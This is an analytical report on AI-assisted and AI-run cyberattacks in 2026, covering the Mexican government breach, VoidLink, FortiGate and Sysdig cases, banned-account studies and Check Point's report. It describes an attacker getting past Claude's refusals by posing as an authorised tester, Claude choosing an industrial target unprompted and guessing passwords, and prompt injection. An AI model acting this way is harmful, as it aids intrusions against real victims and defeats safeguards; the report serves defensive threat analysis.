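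Claude repeatedly objected to the attacker's requests. It warned the attacker about malicious intent early on, and when asked to delete logs and command history, it replied that legitimate testers need to document their actions. According to Live Science, Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that Claude resisted some requests throughout the campaign, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to produce some tools. Trend Micro also saw frequent refusals. The attacker eventually got past the refusals by persistently presenting the intrusions as authorised security work.

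The refusals evidently slowed the attacker and may have prevented some actions. Gambit's totals don't show how many requests the attacker gave up on. But 5,317 commands went ahead, so the refusals did not protect the victims as a group. Asking for proof of authorisation is of limited use if the model can't reliably check the answer.

Anthropic told Claims Journal that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It confirmed that the attacker had kept testing Claude until the safeguards failed, and said Claude still refused some demands after the campaign was under way. The company also said that it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse. Anthropic's statement is important support for Gambit's account, because the company had little reason to accept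 an embarrassing story that its own records contradicted, but it does not confirm how much data the attacker stole.

OpenAI said it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that broke its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Given the 2,597 reports that Gambit recovered, this can't be true of everything the attacker asked OpenAI's models to do. OpenAI may have been referring only to the attempts it had identified, which might not have included the analysis of server data. A request to summarise a server's settings looks much like ordinary IT work, so it could have attracted less attention than a request for an exploit.

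The victims' own defences didn't expose the breach. Check Point Research observed that the attacker's mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring had exposed every operation in its spring digest.

### The water utility

The most alarming target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, from May 2026, draws on more than 350 items from the recovered material, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

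A water utility typically has an office network for email, invoices and purchasing, and an operational technology network that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. An intruder in the office network can steal documents, while one in the operational technology network might be able to interrupt the water supply.

The attacker got into the office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network with the industrial side. Without having been told to look for industrial equipment, it identified what the server was for, rated it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control systems.

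Dragos' analysis therefore supports the claim that Claude recognised an industrial target, which is narrower than the claim that AI attacked a water supply. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude supplied the idea of targeting them and the background knowledge within hours of the office network being breached. An attacker looking for identity records might otherwise have ignored the server. But recognising a target is much easier than operating a water system, which Claude was never in a position to try. Dragos concluded that current models made industrial systems more visible to attackers already inside an office network, but did not give attackers new capabilities specific to those systems.

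Dragos also estimated that AI had cut the development of attack tools to hours, from the days or weeks it believes such work traditionally takes. The files show that Claude wrote all of a 17,000-line program that the attacker used after breaking in, and took another piece of software from a basic version to a production-grade one in two days.

### Old systems and missing fixes

The utility seems to have held up better than most of the other victims. Dragos calls the compromise of the utility's office network significant, but SOCRadar reports that the attacker had difficulty moving to other systems because the utility had patched and maintained its systems and managed its passwords more carefully. The attacker took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids.

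The attacker had exploits for 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and some of the victims' systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Michoacán's state government stored the passwords for 2,000 user accounts as readable text. According to Hackread, Gambit's researchers thought that updating software, changing passwords and dividing networks into smaller parts could have stopped the attacker.

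Trend Micro also saw the attacker fail at some well-defended organisations, where the agent could find no route for lateral movement. Because the attacker and the AI were the same and only the defences were known to differ, these failures help show the effect of the defences, though the attacker may have given up sooner on organisations with fewer identity records. They suggest that AI made the attacker faster at exploiting weak networks without making strong ones easy to enter.

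The agencies' neglect explains much of how the attacker got in, but not how one person could examine 305 servers and work through nine organisations in seven weeks. AI probably made the most difference to the speed and scale of the attack.

### Nine agencies or ten, and how many records

Accounts of the breach give different totals, mostly because Gambit published its findings in two stages and writers counted different things.

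| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 organisations | Gambit's April report | Named federal, state and municipal bodies |
| 10 agencies, with or without a financial institution | Accounts of Gambit's February findings | An earlier count |
| 150 gigabytes | Gambit's February findings | Volume of stolen data |
| 195 million records | Gambit's February and April findings | Tax authority only |
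| About 400 million records | Probably a sum of two April figures | Tax authority and Mexico City civil registry |

In February, Claims Journal named eight victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten government agencies and a financial institution, while ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) counted at least ten agencies, including the financial institution. Gambit's April list adds Mexico City's health department to the original eight, for a total of nine. That list is later and more specific, so nine is the better figure. The financial institution may still have been a real victim, since Trend Micro saw the same group target private companies in finance, aviation and retail.

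The total of nine depends on how organisations are counted. The list has the Jalisco state government as a single victim, although SOCRadar reports that the attacker installed hidden malware across 20 of its agencies. It also includes the water utility, which is not an agency in the usual sense.

Gambit's total of 195 million taxpayer records exceeds Mexico's population, which was 132.3 million in 2024 according to the Auditoría Superior de la Federación, the federal audit office. Tax records may also include companies, people who have died and duplicates, and the total does not show how many individuals the breach affected.

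Adding about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry gives 415 million, which is probably where the total of about 400 million comes from. (Live Science prints the civil total as 295, evidently an error.) A civil registry records births, marriages and deaths, so one person can appear several times, and many people will be in both databases. The sum also leaves out the tax authority's 52 million directory records, 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly 6 million property records, which would bring it to about 488 million. "Hundreds of millions of records" is accurate and precise enough.

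The 150 gigabytes is compatible with these numbers. Spread over 415 million records, it comes to about 360 bytes each, enough for a few lines of text such as a name, an address and a tax number. But the 150-gigabyte figure dates from February and the civil registry total from April, so the two may not describe the same files.

### What the agencies said

None of the agencies' reported responses confirmed Gambit's account. The table below shows what the attacker took or reached, as summarized by SOCRadar, and the agencies' responses, as reported by Claims Journal.

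| Organisation | Main data or access | Response in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle and 3.6 million property-owner records | No immediate comment |
| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
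| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had identified no breach |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment |
| Monterrey water utility | Procurement records and suppliers' bids | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas | The system that manages user accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | Not among the victims named in February |

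The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The institute could be sincere even if Gambit is right, because an organisation can miss the theft of 13,800 records. Gambit's estimate of tens of millions more covers records the attacker could access, whether or not they were taken.

Jalisco's denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The state said the attack had affected only federal networks, while Gambit described access to 37 of Jalisco's database servers as well as the patient records. Gambit's account is much more detailed than the state's, and Trend Micro's work supports its broader claims. But Trend Micro didn't name the six government bodies it saw, so its work can't settle the dispute over Jalisco.

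SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the breach. Claims Journal had received no immediate comment from the authority, which may have responded later. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) reports that the authority had also denied a different breach on 30 December, after claims that someone was selling 120,000 digital tax receipts. That denial concerned a mobile invoicing app and came two months before Gambit's announcement, so it is not evidence against Gambit's findings.

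Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but Claims Journal could not determine whether these included the Claude case. The national digital agency would not comment on the breaches but said cybersecurity was a priority.

### The unidentified attacker

As of December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have identified the attacker. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracked, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reported in May that no suspect had been named. Trend Micro described the attacker only as a Spanish-speaking individual or group. The number of people involved is also uncertain. Most accounts of Gambit's technical report describe one operator, but Live Science refers to a small group, and investigators may not be able to tell from logs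 of typed instructions whether several people shared a keyboard or an account.

Similar intrusions continued after February. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attack on a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 and found related infrastructure still in use in June. The same campaign affected federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and its operators also relied on commercial AI models. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's case alongside this activity but does not explicitly say the same people were responsible. If they were, the account bans and publicity did not stop them for long.

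## January to June 2026: how common AI-run intrusions were

In July 2026, Check Point Research concluded that AI now "runs the operation" and that this had spread from states to ordinary criminals. Besides the Chinese-linked campaign and the Mexican breach, which drew attention partly because they were unusual, it cited four less famous cases: attack software called VoidLink, a mass password theft known as Bissa Scanner, a series of break-ins through FortiGate firewalls, and a database theft in May. AI mattered in all four, but only the investigators of the database theft described it as running part of an intrusion.

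### VoidLink

VoidLink was software for controlling computers that an attacker had already compromised, not an intrusion itself. It had more than 30 add-ons and was so well made that Check Point's researchers first took it for months of work by a team, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026).

The developer then left a server open to the internet. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes the files on it, including source code and detailed development plans in Chinese. The files suggested that one person had built VoidLink with TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding agent from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025. By 4 December, a week later, the software worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

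The researchers also gave the plans to a version of the same tool, which began producing code much like VoidLink's. This is good evidence that AI could have written most of VoidLink. But the developer had supplied a small existing program as a starting point, and still had to know what to ask for, test the results and refine the plans.

The time AI saved is harder to estimate. Check Point's digest compares the single week with a "normal" effort of 30 weeks by three teams, but the 30-week figure comes from the development plans, which an AI model wrote. Nobody has measured how long human programmers would have needed.

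Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) reported in January that nobody had used VoidLink in an active attack. If a person had used the finished malware to break into a company, the intrusion would have counted as AI-advised, no matter how little of the code a human wrote.

### Bissa Scanner and the FortiGate firewalls

An open server also exposed the Bissa Scanner operation. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* credits the analysis to Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42, and says the server had been active since at least September 2025. According to The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (22 April 2026), the attacker's software could scan millions of internet-facing systems, and its logs recorded more than 900 successful break-ins. The software automatically collected passwords and access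 keys, more for AI services than for any other kind. The attacker, apparently one person, then concentrated on the most valuable victims, particularly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail.

The attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to understand the scanner's code, find out why it missed some targets and improve how it collected data. But the scanner, an ordinary program, carried out the break-ins. Check Point Research acknowledged that AI had stayed "one step back from exploitation". The break-ins were highly automated, but scanners and worms have worked that way for decades. The investigators notified the major victims and brought in law enforcement.

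Bissa Scanner compromised far more organisations than the handful Anthropic confirmed in the Chinese-linked campaign, but its intrusions used much less AI. A large number of victims is therefore poor evidence that AI ran an attack.

The same caution applies to the FortiGate case. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between a company's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. Amazon's threat intelligence team found the attacker's server during routine work, and AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that it held unprotected attack plans, victims' settings and source code. The firewalls' owners had left the administration pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker didn't need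 a vulnerability to get in.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and generate commands. AWS did not name the services, but Check Point identified them as DeepSeek and Claude. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems they had failed to get into. Going by AWS's account, the campaign was mostly AI-advised.

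AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools, but could not repair a failed exploit or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan. Their notes recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed fixes or closed off access, and they usually moved on to easier victims. Even so, they stole complete password databases from several organisations and tried to reach backup servers, which attackers sometimes do before deploying ransomware. AWS did not report any ransomware afterwards. It shared indicators of compromise with its partners and published two of the attacker's network addresses.

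This is the best evidence from the period that AI helped a fairly weak attacker. The attacker's progress inside some of the networks is more persuasive than the 600 firewalls, because the attacker seems to have depended on AI at every stage. Ordinary software can also try common passwords on thousands of machines. AWS thought the same campaign would once have taken a larger and more skilled team, which is an expert's estimate much like Gambit's in the Mexican case.

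### The database theft of 10 May

The strongest evidence of AI running an intrusion came from Sysdig, a cloud security company. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how an attacker got in through an unpatched data-analysis program, found passwords for the victim's cloud account, used them to get the key to another server, and copied an internal database from it. The work on that server took less than two minutes.

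Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, inferred from the recorded commands that the attacker had used an agent. The commands included guesses about the contents of an unfamiliar database, reused information that earlier commands had returned, and formatted their output more for a machine than for a human reader. One block began with a comment in Chinese about looking for what else to do, which would be odd in a script prepared in advance. The commands also came from six network addresses at a pace a person could hardly have matched by typing.

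Clark conceded that a well-written human script could show any one of the formatting signs, and relied on several appearing together. This inference is reasonable but is weaker evidence than a provider's logs. Sysdig (2026) later acknowledged that it had seen what the agent did but not the model behind it.

Sysdig said the whole attack took under an hour, and Check Point repeated this. But Sysdig's timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, which is almost 69 minutes. Of those, 48 minutes passed between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud passwords, leaving about 21 minutes of visible activity.

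The gap also makes it unclear how automated the attack was. A person may have looked over the stolen passwords and decided what to do next, or nobody may have been involved. Sysdig attributes only the post-compromise activity to an agent. The final 113 seconds left hardly any time for anyone to approve individual steps, so that stage was probably unattended, but a person may have supervised the intrusion as a whole. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, describes the attack as driven entirely by AI, which goes further than this evidence.

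Clark called it the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that Sysdig's team had captured. The Hacker News (2026) reports that earlier attackers who used the same vulnerability had explored similar targets, including decoy systems, by hand. Sysdig may have failed to recognise earlier agents, but it records cloud attacks professionally and still regarded an agent-driven one as new in May 2026. It recorded another on 12 June, when an attacker's automated hacking tool ran on an AI model that someone else had left exposed.

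### The 832 banned accounts

Investigators found most of these cases because an attacker was careless, so the cases can't show how common AI-run intrusions were. The study of 832 Claude accounts by Guru and colleagues comes closer to a count. Anthropic banned the accounts in the year to March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to the MITRE catalogue, producing 13,873 observations. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary dated 3 June, describes the 832 as "just a subset" of the accounts the company banned in that period.

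| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3 percent |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7 percent |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9 percent |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9 percent |
| Lateral movement | 6.5 percent |

These categories record which technique an account worked on. An attacker who asked Claude to write a program for copying files is counted the same way as one who had Claude copy the files itself. The share of attackers who let an agent navigate a network on its own may therefore be lower than 6.5 percent.

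About 80 percent of the accounts had used Claude Code, a tool that can act inside a victim's network. However, the most common uses were building malware and hiding it, so an attacker's use of Claude Code does not by itself show that AI ran the intrusion.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

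The increase was large, but nearly all of it was from low to medium risk. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security blogger's summary of a joint analysis by Verizon and Anthropic, reports that under 1 percent of 793 accounts from almost the same period, or fewer than eight, were high or critical risk. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have caused part of the increase. The score measures how worrying an account looks, and an account can score well above zero without any known victim.

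The attackers' activity changed less than the scores did. Searches for user accounts inside a network became 8.9 percent more frequent, and phishing became 8.6 percent less frequent. But the median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and lateral movement made up only 0.7 percent of all observations. Check Point cites the study as evidence that attackers were moving from initial access to work inside the network, and the study does show a small shift in that direction.

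Counting techniques can also miss what made an attack dangerous. The group behind the Chinese-linked campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its distinguishing feature was a framework that let Claude carry out one stage after another. Because the MITRE catalogue has no category for this, the study's percentages don't reliably show how many other attackers had built something similar.

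### Why banned accounts are not a sample of attacks

The study includes only attackers who used Claude and were noticed by Anthropic. Suppose 1,000 attackers tried to break into haulage companies like Harrow Freight in one year, 100 of them used Claude, and Anthropic caught 30. If two of those 30 used Claude for lateral movement, the share would be 6.7 percent, close to the figure in the study. But it would be no evidence about the 70 Claude users Anthropic missed, or the 900 attackers who used another company's model or no AI.

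The accounts that Anthropic caught may also differ from those it missed. A request for malware is easier to recognise than a request to list the users on a server, which an ordinary administrator might make, so the study could understate the use of Claude inside networks. Skilled attackers may also have been better at avoiding detection. On the other hand, the study needed enough detail to classify each account, so people who used Claude heavily may be over-represented.

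The study also counts accounts rather than intrusions. One attacker can open several accounts, and someone who asks for malware may never use it. The study is useful evidence of what known attackers wanted from Claude, but nobody can turn its percentages into a share of all cyberattacks.

### The evidence that less had changed

The best-known count of breaches is an annual report by the American telecoms company Verizon. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from almost a hundred contributors. However, the report's findings on AI rest on the 793 Claude accounts, so they largely overlap with the study by Guru and colleagues and don't independently support it.

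Verizon also measured how unusual the attackers' requests were. The median technique that attackers researched or used with AI already appeared in 55 known examples of malware. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with one or no known examples. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, but according to CGTN (2026), Verizon also warned that this assessment might already be obsolete.

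This is strong evidence that AI was not inventing new kinds of attack, but weak evidence against automation, because an agent could break into Harrow and take the payroll without human help using only 20-year-old techniques. Verizon's conclusion agrees with Check Point's own statement that the techniques were mostly familiar.

Verizon's wider figures don't show how common AI-run intrusions were either. Attackers most often got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, which they did in 31 percent of breaches. AI may have helped them write exploits faster, but organisations had also become slower at installing fixes. The median time rose from 32 to 43 days, which would have helped attackers with or without AI. The data also end in November 2025, before the Mexican breach and the FortiGate and Sysdig cases.

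*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a May 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, challenged the larger claims more directly. It described autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational" and VoidLink as an outlier. It presented the Mexican breach as more representative than the Chinese-linked campaign because the attacker in that breach had directed every stage. It cited the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, but noted that most relied on existing methods.

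CSIS was right that unattended intrusions were rare, at least among documented cases. Its argument is weaker for supervised intrusions such as the one in Mexico, where Claude carried out thousands of commands under a person's direction. Calling that intrusion aspirational would overlook most of what had changed.

CSIS also thought that moderately capable attackers gained the most, because they could check AI's output but had lacked the people to work at this scale. The Mexican breach fits this well. The FortiGate attacker is a partial exception, because they had limited skill but still achieved considerable success with AI's help, mainly against poorly protected networks.

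Research on cybercrime forums supports the more modest view. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes the reality as "prosaic". It found that criminals had widely adopted AI coding by early 2026, but only those who already had skills used it effectively. Check Point's digest similarly found that most forum users typed requests for malware into a chatbot as if it were a search engine. Forums probably lead researchers to underestimate what the best attackers could do, since Check Point also observed that capable attackers left far fewer traces there.

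### Which models criminals used

By mid-2026, most criminals did not seem to be running good models on their own computers. If they were, AI companies' records would be much less informative. Check Point's digest found criminals at every skill level interested in self-hosted models, which would free them from safeguards and account bans. But those who tried them complained of errors and high costs, and one seller of attack tools called self-hosting "more of a burden than something productive". Estimates of the cost of a usable system ranged from $5,000 to $50,000.

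Check Point reported in July that criminals had come to regard chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, as technically weak, and that mostly low-skilled people used them. A breach of WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Most serious users went back to ordinary commercial models, sometimes through stolen accounts like those that Bissa Scanner collected.

The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, may be closer to an ordinary criminal operation than any of the other cases. Its members preferred Chinese commercial models, which they considered less restricted. They discussed using a local model to analyse stolen data but admitted they did not know how. The group's administrator used AI to build a management tool in three days and warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

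Going by Check Point's description, the group mainly used AI for advice. It also preferred Chinese models, so a study of Claude accounts could easily miss it. Because criminals depend on commercial models, providers' records are useful, but only if the provider whose models they use looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

### Ordinary attacks by mid-2026

Check Point had good reason to suspect that the known cases were only a fraction of the total. Nothing in VoidLink's finished code showed that AI had written it, so there was almost certainly more AI-written malware in circulation than anyone had identified.

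That argument is less convincing for AI-run intrusions. An agent working inside a network has to send commands, and its behaviour can give it away, as it did in Sysdig's case. Many victims would not have noticed or kept the necessary records, so some AI-run intrusions probably went unrecognised. But these hidden cases were not necessarily common, and the available counts suggest that attackers mostly used AI to prepare.

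By mid-2026, "largely automating" therefore fairly described how some attackers wrote their software, and a small number of supervised intrusions, but not ordinary attacks. If a criminal had broken into Harrow that June, AI might well have written the malware or the phishing email, but a person would probably still have worked out how to get from the web server to the payroll.

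## July 2026: what the Check Point report says and what it rests on

Check Point Research published its second annual AI Security Report on 14 July 2026. The 56-page report argues that over the previous twelve months, AI moved from assisting attacks to operating them. It gathers the main evidence on AI-run intrusions, which was already public.

Finkelstein signed the introduction, and Fred Streefland, the company's global field CISO (chief information security officer), wrote the recommendations at the end. The chapters in between have no named authors. Four present research, one each on attacks that use AI, attacks against AI systems, forged identities, and the data employees share with AI tools. A fifth describes Check Point's products. The chapter on attacks that use AI is nine pages long, and only about two of those pages deal with AI operating live intrusions.

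### The attack chapter

An attacker first needs a capable model, usually an ordinary commercial one. According to Check Point Research, criminals also resell stolen access to AI services, and the attacker behind Bissa Scanner took login details for such services from more than 30,000 exposed files. Attackers then have to get past the model's safeguards. AI companies quickly block one-off tricks, so attackers have moved to methods that keep working from one session to the next.

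Much of the chapter is about malware. Usually, AI helps write the malware, but the finished program contains no AI. VoidLink is the main example, and groups linked to Pakistan, Russia and North Korea have also built malware this way. More rarely, malware running on a victim's computer requests new commands from an AI model. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the first known case in July 2025, but Check Point Research considered this program and a similar piece of ransomware still closer to proofs of concept.

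Because finished code seldom shows that AI helped write it, the researchers advise analysts to assume by default that AI helped make an attacker's tools. That may be a sensible precaution, but an analyst who makes that assumption can't then count those tools as evidence that the use of AI is spreading.

The Mexican breach is the only live intrusion in the chapter that gets a full case study. The chapter also mentions an open-source tool, released by legitimate security researchers in late 2025, that turns Claude Code into an agent for attack and defence. Criminals had taken an interest in it, but Check Point Research gave no example of anyone using it in a crime.

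Other criminals sell finished products to buyers who need no skill with AI. One phishing service searches a stolen mailbox for financial details and writes a scam email in its owner's style. Another sells AI voice agents that phone people and persuade them to give away one-time passcodes. These are some of the most automated crimes in the chapter, but they mostly automate deception. Such a service might trick the payroll clerk at Harrow Freight, the fictional haulage company, into paying a false invoice without anyone exploring Harrow's network.

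The chapter ends with AI's effect on software vulnerabilities. AI helps defenders find and fix flaws, but it also helps attackers turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit within hours, and governments have shortened their patching deadlines in response. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release for fear of misuse. Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations access and committed $100 million in usage credits. In its first month in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software, the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It also produced a working exploit on the first attempt in roughly 83 percent of cases.

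Check Point Research's May 2026 digest reported that, on the same set of Firefox tests, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2 successful exploits and Mythos produced 181. These results are strong evidence of what a capable model could do for an attacker. But Anthropic obtained them with its own model, and the Glasswing findings came from defensive work, so neither is evidence that attackers had anything similar.

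Check Point Research qualified the chapter's thesis, writing that the techniques were mostly familiar and that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs". The remark about judgment comes from a passage on building tools, but it also fits the Mexican breach, where the attacker kept correcting Claude. It fits much less well with some of the company's statements promoting the report.

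### Attacks on AI, forged identities and workplace data

The chapter on attacks against AI begins with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. If Harrow used an AI assistant to sort its email, for example, an outsider could send a message with hidden instructions to forward invoices. The attack can work because language models don't reliably separate the material they are processing from the instructions they should follow.

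Check Point Research reported that its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of what it observed. The company took this as a sign that attackers were using prompt injection in practice, since long prompts often include web pages or documents. The chapter also cites a study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly one for every 78,000. Some came from marketers who wanted AI tools to describe their products favourably.

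Most of the chapter covers other weaknesses. Attackers have tampered with the settings files and add-ons that AI agents trust, taken over AI servers left open to the internet, and planted false information for models to learn or remember. Check Point Research also reviewed 10,000 servers that connect agents to outside tools and found security weaknesses in 40 percent of them.

The identity chapter argues that a voice, a face, a document or a live video can no longer prove who someone is. In one experiment, people trained to spot fakes recognised only about 41 percent of AI-generated faces, and ordinary viewers about 30 percent. In the researchers' own case, an investment scam drew each victim into a chat group of around 90 members, nearly all of them fake. The researchers had so far seen every kind of forgery in use or for sale except fully autonomous, interactive video.

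The workplace chapter uses data from Check Point's customers. Between October 2025 and May 2026, organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without formal approval. High-risk prompts, which shared sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data with an outside AI service, rose from 2 to 4 percent of all prompts. Each month, between 87 and 93 percent of organisations had at least one such prompt.

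The average user sent 70 prompts in May. If all 300 of Harrow's employees did the same, they would send 21,000 prompts, of which about 840 would be high-risk. In a high-risk prompt, a clerk might paste in the payroll, or a manager might ask for a summary of a confidential contract. Check Point Research did not report how often such prompts led to harm.

The increase was also less sudden than the company's publicity suggests. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), the press release for the report, describes high-risk use as doubling "year-on-year", which normally means a comparison with the same period a year earlier, but the data cover eight months. In May, Check Point Research reported rates of 3.2 percent for January and February and 3.6 percent for March and April, and called the risk stable. If the definition stayed the same, more than half of the rise had happened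 by the end of February.

The figures for prompts per user are also hard to interpret. They rose 25 percent, from 56 in December to 70 in May, but many people take time off in December. The May digest gives an average of 78 for March and April, so either use fell afterwards or the two publications counted differently.

Europe had the highest regional rate of high-risk prompts, at 3.95 percent, and Asia-Pacific had the lowest, at 2.88 percent. Check Point Research concluded from this that regulation alone does not prevent risky use. That is probably true, but the comparison can't show what Europe's rate would have been without its privacy laws. Rates varied far more by industry than by region, from 5.91 percent in business services to 0.65 percent in information technology.

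### Where the newspaper's claims came from

The Straits Times opened its story by reporting that AI tools had automated "significant parts" of intrusions. The broader claim that AI has started to "largely automate" cyberattacks comes from what the newspaper labels an AI-generated summary above the article. The article itself uses a similar phrase only for the Chinese-linked campaign, and Check Point Research did not use it.

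The newspaper attributed the claim about minutes to Finkelstein. The same sentence appears without attribution on the first page of the attack chapter. Neither the newspaper nor the chapter gives a measurement to support it. Such a measurement would need to compare how long AI and a skilled attacker took to do a specific task.

The chapter contains no such comparison for any part of an intrusion. The shortest time it gives is less than an hour, for the database theft, and it gives no human time for the same work. The closest it comes is with VoidLink, which took a week, while the researchers had first guessed months. That comparison is about writing software, and the estimate of months was an impression.

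The May digest was more specific about speed, but its evidence was not strong either. Attackers had exploited one flaw within 12 hours of its announcement, before anyone had published a working exploit. In the body of the digest, Check Point Research called this "consistent with" attackers building exploits directly from the announcement, and added that AI was speeding up such work. In the conclusion, it listed exploits built this way within 12 hours as an established example of what AI had changed. By July, Check Point was making an even more general claim and speaking of minutes instead of hours. The claim may still be true, and tests published later in 2026 are better evidence of whether it is.

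Both Claude Code cases came from investigations by other organisations, Anthropic and Gambit. Finkelstein's introduction obscures this by saying "we documented intrusions" and "we watched criminal groups breach government agencies". The later case study describes a single attacker and credits other researchers with reconstructing what happened. The introduction also mentions thousands of commands across dozens of sessions, and the Mexican breach is the only case in the chapter with such counts.

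Check Point Research did carry out some of the chapter's other investigations, analysing VoidLink, the internal messages of the ransomware group The Gentlemen, and malware from FunkSec and a North Korean group. This work is mainly evidence about how attackers choose AI tools and use them to build software. The report depends on Anthropic, Gambit, Sysdig and other outside investigators for its claim that AI now runs intrusions.

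The newspaper wrote that the report was based on intelligence from more than 100,000 customer organisations, and that Check Point analysed around 200 million blocked attacks a day. But the figure of 100,000 appears in the report only in the company description on the last page, as the number of organisations Check Point protects. Check Point's telemetry supports the findings on prompt injection and workplace data, while the opening of the attack chapter gives that chapter's basis as "public reporting and real incidents".

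This difference matters because searching 200 million attacks a day for AI-run intrusions could have given some idea of how common they were, which the study of banned Claude accounts could not. The report contains no count of AI-run intrusions.

### What changed in the retelling

According to The Straits Times, Check Point Research had recorded instances where AI "autonomously executed cyberattacks". Finkelstein's introduction applies "autonomously" to "exploitation workflows", which are only part of an attack, and adds in the same sentence that there was "minimal human direction". At Harrow, an agent might break into the web server by itself, while a person chose Harrow beforehand and decided afterwards what to steal. The newspaper's wording would cover those two decisions as well as the break-in.

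Check Point's publicity also gave the human a smaller role than its report did. The report lists the 5,317 commands next to the 1,088 instructions that the attacker typed. Check Point left the instructions out of both its press release and its blog, and wrote on the blog that the human "set the architecture in motion" while AI "ran the operation". The attacker did much more than set it in motion, typing an average of 32 instructions per session.

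Finkelstein's wording changed too. In the introduction, Finkelstein writes that the barrier of expertise between capable attackers and the rest "has been compressing steadily". In the press release, Finkelstein says that it "is disappearing" and that AI is running, "as a sole operation", what once required a skilled team. The report has no case in which AI ran an entire operation alone.

A claim about the most dangerous attackers similarly changed as it was repeated, from little human involvement to none. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic wrote that these attackers built systems in which a model carried out one stage after another "with minimal human input". Check Point Research cited the study and described attackers who chained stages together "without needing to step in themselves". Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* says they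 did this "without requiring human intervention". But in Anthropic's main example, the Chinese-linked campaign, people approved the key steps.

The press release is also unclear about which AI did what in Mexico. Claude Code did the hands-on work, while GPT-4.1 analysed the data. But one sentence names Claude Code and then GPT-4.1, and mentions the 5,317 commands directly after GPT-4.1, so a reader could easily credit them to the wrong model. Davison's (2026) retelling of the passage in *AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks* reads as if GPT-4.1 had run them. The blog post is clearer, and names Gambit as the source where the press release credits only "industry reports".

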